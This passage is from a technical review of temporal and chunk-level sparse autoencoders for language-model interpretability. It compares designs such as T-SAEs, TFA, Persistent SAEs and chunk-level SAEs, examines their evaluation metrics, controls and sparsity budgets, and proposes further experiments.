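$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mean}} = \ell(\mu_A, \mu_A), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(\mu_A,\mu_B) + \ell(\mu_B,\mu_A)\big].$$

Mean-Chunk applies Der and colleagues' method for turns to chunks. Cross-Chunk is trained to predict the mean of each of two adjacent chunks, $A$ and $B$, from the other. Leaving out a detail of $A$ that doesn't help predict $B$ doesn't increase the error, so the limited number of latents should go to what the two chunks share. Joint-Chunk combines both objectives, with 80 percent of the weight on reconstructing its own chunk and 20 percent on predicting the neighbour. It can use only the first half of its latents for the prediction.

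To estimate how much of a neighbouring chunk's mean can be predicted at all, the researchers trained a predictor with no sparsity limit, which explained 68 percent of the variance. Joint-Chunk explained 67 percent with at most 128 active latents on average. The model read the two chunks separately, but they share language, genre and formatting as well as subject, and all of these contribute to the figure. Cross-Chunk therefore removes only the surface features that are peculiar to one chunk.

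### Do per-token SAEs favour surface features?

*Beyond Token Scale* argues that the loss rewards reproducing words and formatting at every position, and that these compete with meaning for the same few latents. To test this, the researchers trained BatchTopK, a T-SAE and the three chunk-level SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 open model, using a billion tokens of the Pile. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 128 active per token for BatchTopK and the T-SAE and 128 per chunk for the others.

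For 1,000 latents chosen at random from each dictionary, a language model examined ten texts that strongly activated each latent. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of its texts shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could fully explain. This was true of 34.8 percent of latents for Mean-Chunk, 17.2 percent for BatchTopK and 16.8 percent for the T-SAE. The margin of error with 1,000 latents is about 3 points, so sampling error does not explain Mean-Chunk's higher share on this measure.

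The set-up puts per-token SAEs at a disadvantage because the judge couldn't see the activation values. It couldn't tell which word had triggered a latent, so a concept expressed by one phrase in a long text would be hard to spot. The T-SAE also differed from the original, using a temperature of 0.1 in the contrastive loss, where the formula published by Bhalla and colleagues has none. A low temperature weakens the pressure on codes that already match, so the low score may reflect this version more than T-SAEs in general.

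Predicting a neighbour showed its clearest advantage in the retrieval test. For each query chunk, the correct answer was another chunk from the same document, mixed with 748 chunks of the same length from other documents. The query and the correct chunk shared at most 10 percent of their words. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct chunk in its top five 77.0 percent of the time, against 64.1 percent for the T-SAE, the best per-token method. The researchers averaged the codes of both per-token SAEs over the chunk, so averaging alone can't account for the difference.

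However, Cross-Chunk trained on nearly the same task as the retrieval test, since its loss rewards codes that indicate what kind of text surrounds a chunk. The T-SAE's probe for the source question has the same problem. The comparison also used the T-SAE's whole dictionary, including the 80 percent of latents that the contrastive loss did not apply to. Its high-level group alone might have retrieved better when few words overlap.

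A test with subject labels is less directly related to the training objective. The researchers encoded 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields and measured how well the fields separate overall (silhouette), how often a paper's nearest neighbours come from its own field, and how often the nearest earlier papers correctly predict a later paper's field.

| | Silhouette | Neighbours from same field | Later papers classified correctly |
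|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.086 | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| T-SAE | 0.102 | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 0.068 | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 0.100 | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk is slightly worse than BatchTopK on all three, even though it has twice the share of high-level latents. Having more latents that a judge recognises as concepts evidently doesn't make the code better at separating subjects. Cross-Chunk's advantage of about 3 points suggests that the prediction target helps more than the larger unit does. The advantage varies by field, with the per-token SAEs doing better on economics and mathematics.

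### Backtracking without "wait"

One experiment tested whether latents detect reasoning itself or only the words that often accompany it. For example, "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait", a typical cue for backtracking, but no change of plan, while "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" changes the plan without the cue. The researchers used a language model to write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and induction. For each SAE, they chose the latent that best picked out each kind and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5 percent of ordinary documents. They then rewrote 100 held-out passages in two ways, one keeping the reasoning but removing the cue words, and the other keeping the cue words but removing the reasoning.

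On the original passages, the T-SAE had the highest recall, averaged over the five kinds. Mean-Chunk detected 66 percent of backtracking passages without cue words, while both per-token SAEs detected under 5 percent, evidently because their latents had learned to respond to the usual cue words.

However, the researchers tailored the rewritten texts against the per-token SAEs. They took the words on which the BatchTopK and T-SAE latents had fired, removed them from the cue-free texts, and added them to the texts without reasoning. They did nothing equivalent for the chunk-level latents. They call this a stress test anchored to the baselines, and argue that someone searching for reasoning without tell-tale words would face this situation. That describes the use case fairly, but texts written to avoid whatever triggers Mean-Chunk might have lowered its score too.

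The combined score for reasoning is the average of how often a method detects reasoning without cues and how often it rejects cues without reasoning. A detector that never fired would score 50 percent, more than BatchTopK (46.6 percent) or the T-SAE (25.9 percent). Three versions of Joint-Chunk, with different weights on predicting the neighbour, scored 59.2 to 64.0 percent, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

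The results also depended on how the researchers combined scores across a document. A per-token latent normally counted as detecting a passage if it exceeded its threshold at any token. When the researchers first averaged the codes over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, BatchTopK's recall on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points, and its rejection rate for passages with cues but no reasoning rose by 24 points. The T-SAE's results changed by at most 5 points.

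Mean-Chunk does better than per-token SAEs on reworded passages partly because it ignores where a word appears. Like turn averages, it also loses the position of an event. If a latent for a change of plan fires on a 128-token chunk, a reader can tell that the plan changed somewhere in those tokens but not at which sentence. Cross-Chunk loses more, because its training objective does little to make it encode an event that happens in one chunk and leaves no trace in the next.

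## What the designs share and what the tests can show

All of these designs reconstruct activations as weighted sums of dictionary directions, as an ordinary SAE does. They differ in where they build in the assumption about token order and in how much of it their designers fixed before training.

| Design | Where the assumption sits | Fixed in advance | What is sparse | How far back it sees | Models |
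|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | Training loss | Which fifth of the latents should be slow | The code at each token | One token during training, none afterwards | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B, a short run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| TFA | Attention layer | The split into a predictable and a novel part | The novel code only | To the start of the sequence | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Persistent SAE | Recurrence | Exponential fading, with no way to reset a state | The token-wise code, not the state | The whole sequence in principle, a token or two for most latents | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B, and eight more for the learned rates |
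| Temporal crosscoder | Window | The window's length, and one value per latent in it | One code per window | The window | Synthetic data and language-model activations |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Span | Equal weight for every token in a turn | One code per turn | The whole turn | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Chunk-level SAEs | Span, and for Cross-Chunk the training target | Chunk lengths, and equal weight for every token | One code per chunk | The chunk | Qwen3.5-9B |

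The first three designs are causal: the code at a token does not depend on later tokens, so a monitor could use them while a model is still writing. Crosscoders and the span-based SAEs read a whole window, turn or chunk at once, so their code for a token can depend on later text.

### Metrics that repeat the training objective

A good score is evidence for a design only if the design could have trained successfully and still scored badly. Several metrics in this literature do not meet this condition.

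Smoothness is the plainest case. A T-SAE's loss rewards codes that agree on adjacent tokens, so a smooth high-level group shows that training worked. In a Persistent SAE, smoothness follows from the update rule. Subtracting the old state from the new one gives

$$h_{t,j} - h_{t-1,j} = (1-\lambda_j)\,(a_{t,j} - h_{t-1,j}),$$

so a latent that fires from rest with the value $A$ moves its state by only $(1-\lambda_j)A$. For the slow Gemma latents that Luo and colleagues list, the factor $1-\lambda_j$ is between 0.08 and 0.23. That is small enough for the update rule alone to explain why the slow states are so much smoother than their token-wise codes.

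The T-SAE's probe for a token's source question has the same weakness, because it closely resembles the contrastive task.

For chunk-level SAEs, *Beyond Token Scale* measures a latent's persistence by its "persistence lift", the probability that the latent fires in both of two adjacent chunks minus the probability that it fires in both of two chunks from different documents. Suppose a latent fires in 10 percent of all chunks. It will fire in both of two unrelated chunks about 1 percent of the time. If it fires in both of two adjacent chunks 6 percent of the time, its lift is 0.05. The subtraction is sensible because it gives a latent that fires everywhere a lift of zero.

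Cross-Chunk had the strongest lift, but its loss rewards latents that help predict the neighbouring chunk, and being active in both chunks is an obvious way to do that. The metric also favours common latents. If a latent fires in a share $p$ of chunks, its lift can't exceed $p - p^2$, which is 0.25 for a latent active in half of all chunks and 0.0099 for one active in 1 percent. A perfect latent for a rare subject would therefore score far below a mediocre one for something common, such as formal prose.

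Labels shared by different passages make better tests. Luo and colleagues test their subject probe on source documents it wasn't trained on, so recognising a particular document doesn't help. *Beyond Token Scale* uses a similar test that compares scientific papers by field. Slow latents can still do well on these tests because subjects change slowly, but none of the losses has a term for subject.

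### Counting active values

Most of these papers describe an SAE's sparsity by its $k$, but $k$ counts different things in different designs. The table below gives the number of values that each encoder selects for a 160-token passage and the number of non-zero values that its decoder reads to rebuild one activation. The figures for the Persistent SAE and for TFA's decoder are averages that Luo and colleagues measured on Gemma-2-2B. The rest follow from the nominal budgets, assuming 20 active latents per crosscoder window and 128 per span for the turn-averaged and chunk-level SAEs, as they used on Qwen models.

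| Design | Values selected for the passage | Selected per token | Read to rebuild one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token SAE or T-SAE, $k=20$ | 3,200 | 20 | 20 |
| Persistent SAE, $k=20$ | 3,616 | 22.6 | 560 |
| TFA, $k=20$ for the novel code | 3,200, plus the predictable code | 20, plus the predictable code | 3,678 |
| Crosscoder, five-token windows | 640 | 4 | 20 |
| Chunk-level SAE, 32-token chunks | 640 | 4 | 128, for the chunk's mean only |
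| Turn-averaged SAE, one turn | 128 | 0.8 | 128, for the turn's mean only |

TFA's decoder uses 3,678 non-zero values, more than the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma activation. If these values could all be set freely, a dictionary whose directions span the space could rebuild any activation exactly. But the predictable code has to be a weighted combination of encodings of earlier tokens. The current activation still influences the weights, because the attention layer sets them by comparing it with the earlier ones. TFA's effective number of free values is therefore between 20 and 3,678.

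Most of the Persistent SAE's extra values contribute little, while TFA depends on thousands of its own. On Gemma, keeping only TFA's 320 largest entries gives an FVE of just 0.37. The Persistent SAE still relies on earlier tokens more than its budget of about 20 suggests. Its encoder selects about 23 values at each token, but its decoder reads a state that also includes values from earlier tokens. Luo and colleagues found that 65 to 70 percent of the state's total magnitude on Gemma, and about half on Pythia, carried over from the previous token.

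The crosscoder's figure of 4 values per token assumes that the windows don't overlap. A code at every position requires one window per token, so the encoder is back to selecting 20 values per token.

The span-based SAEs look most efficient because their task is easier. They reconstruct one average and ignore how the tokens differ from it. Their FVE is therefore not comparable with that of a per-token SAE, or of a span-based SAE with a different target. To allow for this, *Beyond Token Scale* divides each SAE's FVE by the FVE of a reference for the same task, which is a perfect copy for reconstruction and a dense predictor with no sparsity limit for predicting a neighbour.

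Mean-Chunk scores 93.8 percent on this measure. Joint-Chunk's normalised score for predicting a neighbour alone would be about 99 percent, because it came within a point of the dense predictor. Yet it leaves a third of the neighbour's variance unexplained. The measure shows how well each SAE does its own task, but it can't rank SAEs by how much information they keep.

The nominal budget also determines how strong the baseline is. Bhalla and colleagues chose $k=20$ to match public SAEs, and Luo and colleagues used the same value. One argument for a temporal prior is that topic latents near the cut-off flicker on and off. A per-token SAE with $k=40$ would keep many of those latents on without a temporal prior. Neither paper trained its baselines at a second value of $k$, so a larger budget might produce some of the same consistency.

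### Controls for averaging and repeated words

A latent or a code can look persistent for reasons that have little to do with order. Averaging makes neighbouring positions alike, documents repeat their own vocabulary, and attention mixes earlier tokens into later ones even in an untrained model. Each control below rules out a different explanation.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | Where researchers used it |
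|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens' codes within a passage | How often each latent fires | Their order | Cagnetta and Acevedo, for the length of firing runs |
| Join sentences from different documents | Order within sentences | The document's subject and vocabulary | Luo and colleagues, for the decay of persistence |
| Average a finished SAE's codes | Smoothing over tokens | Training the encoder together with the prior | Luo and colleagues, for the subject probe |
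| Use the activations with no dictionary | What the language model encodes | The sparse code | *Beyond Token Scale*, for retrieval |
| Match texts by the words they share | Vocabulary | The language model | *Beyond Token Scale*, for retrieval |
| Use an untrained language model | The architecture | Everything learned | Cagnetta and Acevedo, on synthetic sentences |

The two kinds of shuffling test different things. Running the language model on unrelated sentences joined together changes the activations, because the input is no longer a coherent document. A fall in persistence then shows that the activations depend on the document. If the activations are instead shuffled after the model has run on normal text, each one still contains information from its original context, so the test shows whether the dictionary, or the measurement, uses the order of the activations.

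The second kind would suit the Persistent SAE as well as TFA. For a subject probe, the order of tokens within a passage may not matter, since a biology text is about biology whichever sentence comes first. The result for the T-SAE variant trained on random earlier tokens is consistent with this, because it gained more from pairs in the same passage than from strict neighbours. If a benefit remained after the tokens were shuffled, it would come from pooling tokens, which a plain average does with less computation.

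Order should matter more for the garden-path sentences and the stories with marked events, so the missing moving-average baseline leaves the largest gap there.

Untrained models are the least used of these controls but deserve more use. Heap, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the latents got autointerp scores similar to those of latents from trained models. A high score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found something the model learned. The same doubt applies to smooth paths and event-like blocks, since a TFA trained on the overlapping activations of an untrained model might also produce smooth codes.

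### What is known about SAEs in general

Research on ordinary SAEs gives reason to be cautious about any new variety. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs from eight designs on eight measures, including interpretability, how cleanly latents separate concepts, and practical tasks such as removing knowledge from a model. Better scores on the usual proxies, such as reconstruction at a given sparsity, did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, were slightly worse on the proxies but much better at separating concepts.

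Bhalla and colleagues found that the T-SAE reconstructs about as well as its baselines, but this is weak evidence that it is as good, just as a small loss of reconstruction would be weak evidence that it is worse. They also used two tests from SAEBench, autointerp and absorption. None of the benchmark's eight metrics measures whether a latent stays active across tokens, so a temporal SAE could improve exactly as its designers intended without scoring higher.

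Temporal designs make their strongest claims about probing, where SAEs have a poor record. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE codes with ordinary probes in difficult conditions such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and mislabelled examples. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve its performance. SAEs also initially looked promising for probes that combine several tokens, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well.

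Bhalla and colleagues adopted the sparse-probing procedure from that study. Their plots include a probe trained directly on activations, but in the text they claim an advantage only over other SAEs. This is reasonable because a T-SAE computes its code from the activation at one token, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks. It can only put the information in a more convenient form, which matters when a probe is limited to five latents or when a person wants to read them.

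A Persistent SAE's state contains information from earlier tokens, so comparing it with a single token's activation favors the SAE. Luo and colleagues compare the states of slow latents with single-token raw activations in both their maps of subjects and their prompt-injection study. A fairer baseline would average the raw activations over earlier tokens with the same kind of decay. If that average separated the subjects equally well, the SAE's advantage would come from the averaging, though its dictionary would still provide latents that a person can name.

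Training an SAE twice on the same data can also produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. For one SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of latents recurred across seeds. TopK SAEs were more sensitive to the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, and most temporal designs use TopK or BatchTopK.

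Researchers often support a temporal SAE by showing a latent that it has and a per-token SAE lacks. This is limited evidence for the temporal prior, because a second per-token SAE would also have many latents that the first one lacks. Crediting the prior would require training each design with several seeds and counting how often a comparable latent appears in each. The distribution of persistence coefficients is stable in Luo and colleagues' runs, but that doesn't show that the same latents recur, because two dictionaries can have the same mix of fast and slow latents without sharing many of them.

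A temporal prior might improve agreement between seeds, at least for slow latents, because it rules out some of the dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. One could test this by matching decoder directions across seeds, separately for slow and fast latents. Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report this comparison.

### Comparisons run by rivals

Most direct comparisons between temporal designs come from researchers with a competing design. Luo and colleagues retrained the T-SAE and TFA, *Beyond Token Scale* retrained the T-SAE, and the temporal crosscoder team built the benchmark on which crosscoders won. This can skew the results even without bad faith, because researchers know how to tune their own method and usually train a rival's with settings chosen to be uniform across methods.

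The T-SAE's results on Pythia-160M changed when others trained it. Bhalla and colleagues measured a smoothness score of 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group, where lower is smoother. In Luo and colleagues' version, the scores were 0.18 and 0.11 respectively, so the high-level group, which the loss is supposed to make smooth, was the rougher one. On Gemma-2-2B, the two papers' results agree.

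The FVE results on Gemma also differed, with Bhalla and colleagues finding the T-SAE 0.01 below BatchTopK and Luo and colleagues finding it 0.03 below. The difference is small, but it makes the T-SAE's loss in FVE modest rather than negligible.

Part of the explanation may be that these T-SAEs differ slightly. The loss printed in Bhalla and colleagues' paper gives the high-level and full reconstructions equal weight. Luo and colleagues weighted them 0.2 and 0.8. *Beyond Token Scale* used the same proportions but halved the total, added a temperature to the contrastive term, and trained on a different model with 65,536 latents and $k=128$. Bhalla and colleagues have released their trained T-SAEs, so a later comparison on the same models and layers could use those instead of retraining them.

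Lubana and colleagues found that TFA matched BatchTopK on web text from Gemma-2-2B, with an FVE of 0.79 for both, but it fell well behind in Luo and colleagues' test on the same model. Luo and colleagues trained TFA for half as long, read layer 12 instead of layer 15, and gave it the same learning rate as SAEs a fifteenth of its size. Any of these choices could have hurt its performance. The result shows that TFA takes a lot of compute to train well, which is a fair criticism, but it doesn't settle how the two designs compare when both are trained adequately.

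### Depth

Nearly all of these dictionaries come from one middle layer of each model, so they leave open how well activations at different depths can be predicted from earlier tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the overlap between activations at different positions grows from layer to layer, which suggests that late layers should be easier to predict. But Lubana and colleagues found that TFA's prediction was weaker in a late layer.

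A simple model shows why the two results pull against each other. Suppose every activation is the sum of a part that stays the same throughout the passage and a part that is independent at each token, and let $\rho$ be the constant part's share of the variance. The autocorrelation is then $\rho$ at every lag. Predicting an activation from the average of the $n$ activations before it, with the best scaling, explains a share

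$$\frac{\rho^2}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$$

of the variance. With $\rho = 0.3$, this is 9 percent from one earlier token, 27 percent from 20, and close to 30 percent from several hundred. Raising $\rho$ raises all of these figures. TFA's attention layer can learn something close to this average, so it should do better where the autocorrelation is higher.

One possible explanation is that comparisons between layers depend on whether one measures length, variance or autocorrelation. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable component made up 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance by itself. This gap can arise because activations have a large part in common whatever the text, which adds length but no variance. Cagnetta and Acevedo subtract the mean at each position before measuring overlap.

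The way TFA splits the activation between its two components may also matter. Its loss scores their sum, and the novel code can represent persistent information as well as new information. If a few strong directions carry the topic in a late layer, 20 or so novel latents might capture them at each token, leaving attention less room to reduce the loss. Weaker prediction would then reflect this split rather than how much of the activation the past determines.

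The growth with depth also depends on the quantity tracked. Once Cagnetta and Acevedo removed each passage's average activation, overlap grew only through the first half of the network. They also cite Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who used a readout method to find the dominant concept at each position and found that its autocorrelation was largest in the intermediate layers. These results make a peak in the middle layers plausible for content that changes within a passage. They don't explain the late-layer result by themselves, because an average of earlier tokens should best predict the part that stays constant through a passage.

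Training a TFA of the same size at every layer of one model, and fitting the plain scaled average at each layer, would distinguish these explanations. If the average also did worse in late layers, the simple model of a constant part plus independent noise would be wrong for those layers. If the average improved with depth while TFA's predictable component got worse, the problem would be with TFA.
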